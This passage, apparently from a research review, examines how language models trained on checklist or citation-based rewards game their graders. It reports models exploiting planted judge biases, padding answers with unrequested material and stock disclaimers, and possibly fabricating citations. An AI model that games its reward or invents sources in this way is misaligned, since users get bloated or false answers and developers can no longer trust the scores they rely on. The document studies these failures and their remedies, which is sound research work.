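A developer who watched only the weak judge's score would have missed the peak, because that score kept rising until the end of training or very near it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the checklist in its instructions, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the checklist. This likelihood rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the same test, the untrained model scored 75% in medicine with the checklist in its instructions, about twice the highest score that training with the weak judge achieved without it.

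Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by the reason for the mistake. There were three main kinds:

- **Part for the whole (36%).** The item asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge credits a point that the answer only implies, or a claim without the explanation that the item requires.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the exact claim.

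One checklist item, for example, requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge would be wrong to mark this item as met if it accepted the comparison without the dilution, inferred the comparison from a remark about thinner blood, or accepted any sentence about blood volume in pregnancy.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Language models sorted the mistakes, so the percentages are approximate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, finds that checklist judges fail mostly by accepting too much. GPT-4o-mini fits this pattern. It wrongly accepted 19.8% of science items and wrongly rejected only 4.4%. In one experiment the review describes, models in training exploited six of the eight biases planted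 in judges, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

### A better judge with the same checklist

The strong judge removed most of the false credit, but training with it did not produce clearly better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

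The judges working without a checklist also rated the answers on a scale of 1 to 7. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but accuracy fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the checklists leave out. They classified 12,956 checklist items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met 42.5% of the "include" items, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the "avoid" items, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The share of those items met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

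The verdict without the checklist also needs some caution, because the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The accuracy rating was also based on a count, with 5 for one or two minor errors and 1 for five or more false claims. An answer that nearly triples in length will therefore lose marks for accuracy even if the share of false claims stays the same. This may explain much of the verdict. Answers that met more "include" items tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of them (−0.01).

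The reversal was milder on questions from HealthBench, where the panel's majority preferred the untrained model in 57% of cases with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, and they describe the link between one-sided checklists and worse answers as a correlation. Testing whether the link is causal would require changing the checklist or the scoring rule and training again.

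### Coverage up, appropriateness down

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the mismatch between scores and quality mostly to how checklist items are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical checklists from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. They then graded it on HealthBench for coverage, using the checklist written for each question, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria agreed by doctors, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

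Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in every run. In repeat runs that saved the model at intervals, much of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps. One test question reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a wordy answer.

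DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores, and it agreed with doctors almost as well as doctors agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Appropriateness also fell under other judges, by 19 points with GPT-5.6-luna and by 8 with a model from the training judge's family, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Two judges that saw only the question and the two answers also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they judged consistently.

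The researchers could see the problem before training the model, when they edited its answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
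| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |

Paraphrasing an answer should not change its score, so changes of about one point are probably noise. Deleting the most important advice therefore had no detectable effect, and an answer that lost it but named one extra item would score about six points higher. Adding real content raised the score most, which suggests that the model could gain more by writing at length than by merely naming items.

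### Why a sum favours cheap items

Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets item i, and wᵢ the item's weight. The expected value of an additive score is the weighted average of these probabilities. If training raises pᵢ by a small amount Δ, the expected score rises by wᵢΔ divided by the total weight, regardless of how hard the item is or whether the answer meets any of the others. If each unit of improvement in pᵢ takes effort cᵢ, effort raises the score most when spent on the item with the highest wᵢ/cᵢ. When the weights are equal, this is the item that takes the least effort to improve.

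Suppose one item is the correct decision about emergency care and another is a reminder to give the child fluids. The two have equal weight, and the model meets each in 40% of its answers. A great deal of training might improve its clinical reasoning enough to meet the first item in 70% of answers, but adding one stock sentence to every answer would meet the second in 100%, for twice the gain in score.

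GRPO strengthens this preference. If all eight answers to a question get the emergency decision wrong, that item does not affect their ranking and the model learns nothing from it, but the answers that mention fluids still rank above those that don't.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as an argument about what the score favours and does not claim to prove where training must end. Changing the weights to favour important items did not improve appropriateness, which was 25.3 after the researchers tripled the weight of critical items, gave formatting and duplicate items no weight, and deducted points for needless tests. A higher weight favours a hard item over easier ones only if the extra points outweigh the extra effort, and it has no effect on a question where none of the sampled answers meets the item.

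### All-or-nothing groups

The paper's own remedy, ProRubric, changes how the items combine:

1. Before training, a language model sorts the checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In an urgent medical case, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.
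3. It ends the description with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that fails the whole group whatever else the answer contains.
4. During training, the judge marks each group as met or not met. A group counts only if the answer meets all its requirements and avoids the failure clause, and it then earns the combined weight of its items.

One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its checklist had 32 items with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognising an emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the first group and loses all 59 points.

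If the items in a group are independent, the chance of meeting the whole group is the product of their probabilities. Improving item i by Δ therefore raises the chance of earning the group's weight by

Δ × (product of the other items' probabilities)

Suppose a group has three easy items, each met 90% of the time, and one hard decision, met 20% of the time. If the items are multiplied together, an improvement in the hard decision is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, and the same improvement in an easy item by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.16. The hard decision therefore counts 4.5 times as much as an easy item, whereas all four count equally in a sum with equal weights.

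The drawback of multiplication is that almost every answer can fail, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to compare. If the model meets each of the four items only 20% of the time, it completes the group in one answer out of 625. When the researchers put a whole checklist into a single group, all the answers to a question received the same reward about two-thirds of the time.

The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine.

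| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
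| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness item | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus the same item | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and its coverage was slightly higher. Its appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so a model can make up for failing one group by completing another, and extra material still raises the score. Cutting the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss.

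The all-or-nothing rule may matter less than the grouping. A version that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, about the same as ProRubric, and the paper does not claim that the all-or-nothing rule is better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the groups and judged the results, which could have favoured ProRubric. But when another model wrote the groups, appropriateness changed by less than two points.

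Imitation worked better than any of these rewards. When the researchers fine-tuned the untrained model on ready-made answers, each chosen as the best of six by checklist score, its appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing the best of six applies much less optimization pressure than hundreds of training steps. But the ready-made answers may also have been better than anything the small model could write, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that pressure.

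### Missing penalties or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss to checklists that leave out penalties, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The results in the table support both explanations. ProRubric, which groups the items without changing their wording, recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss, and a lack of penalties cannot explain that. But adding one item to the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points. The item required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. If either explanation were complete, combining the two changes should have recovered little more than one alone, but together they recovered 17.1 points.

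The paper doesn't count the new item as part of ProRubric, because the item measures nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria. That makes the gain less surprising, but it also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' argument that the original checklists left this quality out.

The result for a single overall mark is harder to explain. With this method, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer one mark from 1 to 10. This avoids adding up item scores, but it also lets the judge mark down a bloated answer when no item mentions bloat, which may be part of why the method works.

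The size of a penalty also matters. The appropriateness item carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, between a sixth and a third of the total. On a list of 30 equal items in four groups, failing it would lower the score as much as missing seven or eight ordinary items. If it had counted as one item among 31, a model could gain three items by padding an answer, lose one for the padding, and still raise its score. It could then keep padding without further penalty, because it can fail a yes/no item only once.

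Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Eat Your Precision* when they repeated Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with a different training judge. GPT-5.4 compared each trained model with the untrained one, under the same instructions favouring short, accurate answers. The model trained on the weighted sum had a win rate of 3.1%. Adding two general items, one against unnecessary content and one against errors, raised this only to 4.3%. Giving the existing penalties more weight raised it to 8.5%.

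The win rate reached 68.0% when Ryu and colleagues also measured the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, and combined it with coverage so that neither could make up for the other. That seems to favour the explanation based on addition, but the new reward both replaced the sum and introduced a penalty that grows with every unnecessary or incorrect sentence. When they averaged the two measures, which is additive scoring, the share of necessary and correct sentences was slightly higher (55.3% against 53.2%) and coverage was lower (26.2% against 32.5%). A sum can therefore limit padding if the penalty is large and keeps growing, though the model may then leave out too much.

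### Rewarding factual precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model on precision instead of coverage. They used Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and taught it to reason before answering factual questions. A program called VeriScore did the fact-checking, using web search. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they built a version that took less than five seconds. If F of an answer's T claims were true, the basic reward was

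precision reward = F / (T + 1)

The obvious way to raise precision is to say very little. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. The formula used by Chen and colleagues partly protects against this. They added the 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means an answer with one true claim scores only 0.50, while an answer with 50 true claims scores 0.98.

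The table gives averages over six sets of questions. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
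| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, it rose by 24.7 points and the answers contained more true claims than before. But the win rate was 43.5%, because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Rewarding the number of true claims made this problem worse. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

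Chen and colleagues repaired this with a relevance reward. The untrained model writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the trained model's answer and decides which is better overall. The full reward is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where B is 1 if the trained model's answer wins and 0 if it does not. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. With μ = 0.1 and no reward for detail, the win rate rose to 54.4%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the precision reward alone.

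This reward is still a sum, so additive scoring can work when it includes the quality that would otherwise suffer. But even with relevance included, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the win rate from 51.8% to 45.7%, as the model's answers gained facts but became less relevant.

The precision-only model is also a milder case of gaming than the models trained on coverage. It gamed the score by including less relevant facts, which produced part of the gain in precision, but its answers did contain fewer than half as many false claims as the untrained model's. GPT-4o was judging general helpfulness, not checking facts, and a reader who needs reliable information might accept some digression in exchange for fewer false claims.

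### Writing and conversation

Training on a weighted sum did not make every kind of answer worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without checklists preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing in at least 98% of the pairs they could decide. Appropriateness, measured for these tasks with four general criteria, rose by 16.0 points. Science answers became less appropriate, and the paper does not settle why the results differed. Naming an item earned almost nothing under both the writing and the science checklists, so that alone does not explain the difference.

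In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, one clearly and the other narrowly, but appropriateness fell by 7.1 points, mostly because of repetition and unneeded material. In science, the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and appropriateness fell by 11.2 points. The judges disagreed about these answers: DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 99% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90%.

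Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) show in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that an improvement in dialogue can fade as training continues. They trained another 4-billion-parameter model for 600 steps and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests. Its win rate rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8%, then averaged 67.4% over the last third of training, still higher than before training. The total checklist score kept rising during this time, but the score on conciseness items fell steadily. A developer who followed only the total would have trained the model past its best point.

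### From short answers to cited reports

The main experiments used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems have. The problem persisted in the larger models tested. The weighted sum also cut the appropriateness of an 8-billion-parameter model by more than half, and the 32-billion-parameter model in Mahmoud and colleagues' study still earned a growing share of false credit. A more capable model might meet the hard items more easily, which would weaken the incentive to collect easy ones, but it might also be better at finding a judge's mistakes.

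All three studies also used language models to grade the trained models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of model judges against experts on other answers and found reasonable agreement, but the judges may share blind spots with the models they assess. Chen and colleagues left out human fact-checking because of the cost, which an earlier study put at $4 per answer.

The models answered from memory and did not cite sources. Mahmoud and colleagues limited answers to 2,000 tokens, while the research answers in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) average 7,100. The main finding is easier to bury in a long report, but readers of one may also want more breadth than a parent asking about a baby's fever. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions where breadth is part of the goal, the weighted sum scored higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1.

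Developers already train research agents this way. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that writes cited reports and earns most of its reward from a weighted sum of checklist items, with smaller rewards for format, citation quality and the use of search tools. The citation reward may discourage unsourced padding, but it doesn't penalize irrelevant facts that are true and well sourced, like those about immigration law in the answer on Leon Wildes.

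## Preference studies: do raters reward the number of citations?

If people like citations for their own sake, their preferences can be gamed too, and so can any reward model trained on those preferences. Draft B's four useless links might then raise its ratings from readers as easily as they raised its citation count.

### What a vote can reveal

In an arena, a person asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran an arena for models with web search and collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Anyone could take part, and the wider dataset has users in 136 countries.

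An answer with many citations may win because of the citations or because a better model wrote it. Regression tries to separate the two. It estimates how strong each model is from all its votes, then asks whether the answer with more citations wins more often than the models' strengths would predict:

log(p / (1 − p)) = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (A's citations − B's citations)

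Here p is the chance that answer A wins, and the difference in citations is on a standardised scale. If β is zero, knowing which answer has more citations doesn't help predict the vote. Miroyan and colleagues estimated a β of 0.209, which gives A a 55% chance of winning if the two models are equally strong and A is one unit ahead on citations.

Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited and label the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so one more unit of either raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

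However, the label "irrelevant" included both tangential sources and claims that differed only subtly from what the cited page said. A voter could easily miss such a difference, and missing it is not the same as being impressed by a link to an unrelated page.

### What researchers preferred

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same method to questions about scientific literature. Its main voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Its analysis of whether citations supported the text used a sample of 3,000 votes.

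| Coefficient | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In SciArena, bad citations were associated with losing votes about as strongly as good citations were with winning them. If these associations are causal, adding the four useless links to draft A would gain it votes in Search Arena but lose it votes in SciArena. The signs in the table are easier to compare than the sizes because each team standardised its features on its own data.

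Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, re-analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes with more controls. They held constant the length of each answer and how much of its content the other answer lacked. They also allowed effects to vary by subject, type of question and pair of models.

They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured by entropy. If pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i,

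diversity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. If three of the four cite the same paper, diversity falls to 0.81, though the count is still four.

The researchers favoured more varied sources but fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in source diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, though this effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance.

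Citing a new source usually raises both diversity and the count, so the two effects partly offset each other. Citing the same source again raises the count and tends to lower diversity. The finding is therefore mainly evidence against repeated citations, and it doesn't show that researchers want short reference lists.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller set of 169 votes by annotators who had a doctorate or were studying for one. More diversity was associated with an 11.7-point higher chance of winning, and more citations with a 6.5-point lower chance. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list were associated with a 10.1-point drop, so experts do notice something that the bookkeeping items in a presentation score measure.

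### Why the studies disagree

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A researcher who asks about their own field may recognise a cited paper from its author and year, and know that it doesn't fit the claim. Most people who ask a search engine about a new subject can't do that. But the two arenas also differed in their questions, the format of the answers and the training of the voters, so we can't attribute the whole difference to expertise.

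Access to the sources explains less, because Search Arena's voters could click on the citations and SciArena's researchers could also consult the cited papers. Experts may still have been more willing to check the sources, or may have needed to check them less.

How the models found their sources probably matters too. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages from the literature. In Search Arena each system did its own searching, so more citations could reflect a better search. One Perplexity model cited more sources when it retrieved more material, and it also won more of its contests (63.9%, compared with 57.6% when it retrieved less). Some of the raters' apparent preference for citations may therefore be a preference for the material the search found.

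Length is a more serious problem for Search Arena's result. Longer answers make more claims, so they tend to have more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters preferred longer answers, but they appear to have estimated the effects of length and citations separately. If so, a preference for length alone could produce similar positive coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations.

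The estimated effect of citation count on SciArena votes can depend heavily on the controls. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive effect, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one after controlling for length, content and diversity. The samples were not identical, but the votes came from the same group of researchers, so differences in expertise or access cannot explain the change of sign.

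Length can't fully explain the conflicting results, though. The researchers who voted in SciArena also tended to prefer longer answers in Zhao and colleagues' analysis, and irrelevant citations still counted against an answer. Most likely, experts penalise bad citations and the general public mostly doesn't. Whether the public rewards them is much less certain. Running Hou and colleagues' analysis on the Search Arena votes would help answer this, and an experiment that showed people the same answer with and without extra links would help more.

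All of these results are correlations, but they still matter for gaming because a reward model can learn to rely on a feature that has no causal effect on people. Suppose Search Arena's voters wanted longer answers and ignored the links. A reward model trained on their votes could still learn that irrelevant citations are associated with winning, and a writing model trained on that reward would then be rewarded for adding them.

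The number of citations is also a poor measure of what people want from them. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, collected people's citation preferences for 6,000 sentences in eight content categories. They argue that citations should focus on the most important information, because too few make claims hard to verify and too many make a text tiresome to use.

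### LLM judges have preferences of their own

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open-weight language models, which had no access to the sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning in SciArena changes when each feature rises by one standard deviation. Figures in brackets are not clearly different from zero.

| Judge | Diversity | Number of citations | Length | Content the other answer lacks |
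|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four judges favored varied sources more than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically to judge, strongly penalized high citation counts and neither rewarded nor penalized length. The other three rewarded length. A single figure for how often a judge agrees with people doesn't show that padding an answer would raise its score from Gemma, while cutting citations would raise its score from Skywork-Critic.

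In ResearchQA, the human annotators penalised mismatched references, but none of the judges clearly did. Hou and colleagues tested what the judges noticed by altering the reference lists without changing the answers. Scrambling the words of the titles or changing the publication years lowered a judge's preference for the answer with altered references by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to the wrong paper, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant for only two of the four judges.

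These judges therefore react much more to a reference that looks wrong than to a link that goes to the wrong place. They penalized wrong years in the past more than years in the future, although a paper from the future is an obvious error. They may have thought that the sources looked old.

People may share some of these weaknesses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes earlier research on "authority bias", in which an LLM judge may favour an answer with citations even if they are fabricated, and reports that human annotators are also susceptible.

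### Do models invent sources because it pays?

If a reward favours citations and nobody checks them, a model in training might learn to make them up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this explanation against the simpler one that models invent sources because they can't remember real ones. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

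The test has 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Within each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but obscure ones, and 100 concern works that do not exist, so any citation to one of those works is false.

Twelve open-weight models, four versions from each of three families, answered the questions from memory. The base version had only been trained to continue text. The other three came from successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The first stage trained the model to imitate example answers, the second trained it on preferences, and the last produced the released model.

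Each model answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for a long answer, but no mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases of papers and court cases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed those that the databases did not confirm. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was fake, and as clean if it had no citations.

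### The effect of asking for citations

Asking for sources had opposite effects on the base and post-trained models.

| Answers with a fabricated citation | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The difference between the two changes, which statisticians call an interaction, is 47.8 points. It was large in all three fields.

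The base models cited little to begin with and mostly stopped citing altogether when asked for sources, so their fall is not a sign of honesty. The fall also did not persist when Naboulsi added three more models. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much like a post-trained model. With all 15 models, the interaction was 41.5 points, nearly all of it from the rise in the post-trained models.

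A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for fake citations. The prompt for a long answer tested this. Among the original post-trained models, fabrication was 28.4 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for a long answer. The difference was 12.6 points under the analysis exactly as registered.

The two figures differ because of a flaw in the registered plan, which accepted every citation that the databases had marked as real. In a blind check of 20 such citations, eight were fake. Naboulsi therefore had the judge review 6,852 of them, and it rejected 27%. The mistakes had been most common in answers to the prompt that asked for citations, so correcting them widened the gap. Both figures are well above the five-point threshold Naboulsi had set in advance, so length alone does not explain the effect.

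The exact rates are less reliable than the differences between them. About 80% of the citations the judge labeled fake were actually fake, and only Naboulsi checked its labels. The judge also became more likely to label citations fake partway through the work.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to recall it. An invented source would look just as good to a grader who doesn't check, so if models had learned to exploit such graders, they seemed most likely to fabricate on these questions.

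Fabrication on the obscure questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size with 12 models. That chance rose to 83% with 15 models, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

This doesn't rule out reward hacking. A reward based on the number of citations counts fake ones too, whatever the question, so reward hacking might also produce an increase on all questions. But other explanations fit such an increase just as well, and the failed prediction was the part of the study designed to distinguish between them.

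The timing of the increase also fits the theory poorly. Most of it had appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which the models imitate example answers without any reward. Training on preferences added somewhat more, and the last stage added nothing detectable. The models may have learned from the examples that a good answer has references, without learning how to tell whether they remember a real one.

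### A judge that sees only the surface

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to test whether a careless grader would favour the post-trained models. The model used four features of an answer: the number of citations, whether their format was correct, and whether the authors' names and the publications looked plausible. It had no information about whether the sources existed. Naboulsi trained it on answers from one set of models and tested it on 3,600 pairs from another family, each pairing a base model's answer with a post-trained model's answer to the same prompt.

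The preference model chose the post-trained answer 86% of the time. When Naboulsi kept only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the rate fell to 51.6%, close to chance. The model had favored the post-trained answers because they contained more citations.

Naboulsi also concludes, on thin evidence, that plausible names and formatting add almost nothing. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. In the other 48, the preference model chose the post-trained answer 38 times. Plausible details might therefore matter quite a lot when both answers have citations.

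The 86% shows that a grader who counted citations would favour the models that invent more of them. It doesn't measure what people like, because the training data were half base and half post-trained answers, and the preference model apparently learned to tell them apart. Search Arena and SciArena disagree on whether real graders count citations.

### The experiment that would decide it

Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model told to cite sources when it can't look any up will invent some. The prompt for a long answer rules out length as the cause, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

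Settling the question would require an experiment that changes only the reward during training. For example, researchers could divide copies of the same model into three groups and train them all from the same starting point on the same questions. The first group's reward would include a bonus for each citation, the second's would include the bonus only after a check that the source exists, and the third's would ignore citations. All the copies would then take the 900-question test.

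If the reward causes fabrication, the copies rewarded for unchecked citations should invent the most sources, and those rewarded only for real ones should invent fewer. If the copies invent sources because they obey requests for sources, all three groups should do so at similar rates when asked. A fourth group could be trained on a reward model fitted to the Search Arena votes to test whether the public's apparent preference for citations is strong enough to teach a model to make them up.

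## Audits of deployed research systems

An audit gives the same questions to several finished products and scores their reports on more than one measure. If developers have been gaming coverage or citation scores, some products should do well on those scores and badly on others. Such gaps were common in 2025, but the newest audit found fewer. Audits seldom show what causes a gap.

### Products from late 2026

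*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected reports from nine research agents on 40 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-5.5 score them. The responsiveness score measures whether a report meets the requirements of the question, so it is close to a coverage score. The evidence score combines the quality of the sources with how well they back the claims. The synthesis score measures how well a report brings its findings together to answer the question.

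| Product (model) | Responsiveness | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 93 | 86 | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch (LongCat) | 94 | 84 | 83 | 79 | 67 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 91 | 77 | 70 | 67 | 75 |
| Claude Research (Opus 5) | 87 | 70 | 52 | 58 | 45 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 84 | 61 | 47 | 46 | 58 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 79 | 59 | 36 | 47 | 46 |
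| DuMate Deep Research (undisclosed) | 83 | 50 | 35 | 38 | 44 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 81 | 46 | 36 | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 70 | 40 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

Gemini's scores of 81 for responsiveness and 28 for synthesis can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. The judge scores each report's responsiveness on its own, but scores its synthesis by comparing it with the other eight reports. The nine products' synthesis scores must therefore average about 50, whatever their quality.

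Ranks are easier to compare, and the nine products rank in nearly the same order on responsiveness as on synthesis and evidence. Gemini, for example, is seventh on responsiveness and eighth on synthesis. The rank correlation is 0.90 between responsiveness and synthesis, and 0.93 between responsiveness and evidence. GPT Researcher shows the largest difference, but in the opposite direction from what gaming would produce, ranking eighth on responsiveness and fifth on synthesis.

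This is mildly reassuring, but the products differ greatly in overall strength, which could hide smaller trade-offs. One judge also gave all the scores, so a good general impression may have raised them together. The judge was least reliable on evidence, where it matched human preferences in only 58.75% of 80 pairs of reports. Several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes LongCat, the product that ranked second overall.

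Two other audits from October 2026 measured coverage and ranked different models first. In *DRBench Pro*, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 47.8%. In *LifeSearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol met 63.4% of the weighted requirements and Claude Opus 5 met 56.1%. The audits used different questions, and their checklists came from different sources. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and checklists for DRBench Pro. When the researchers rebuilt ten cases with another company's model, Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 10.2 points to 6.0. A model may more easily satisfy a checklist written by a related model, as Crucible did with nuggets written by Llama, even if no one has gamed it.

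Reports with good citations can also have serious omissions. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes an agent that writes reports on start-ups for venture capital investors. Two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found full support for 84.2% of the claims. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the reviewers found nine material issues that the reports had left out. At 12 cited claims per report, an 84% support rate leaves few reports without a flaw, and a citation score does not measure omissions.

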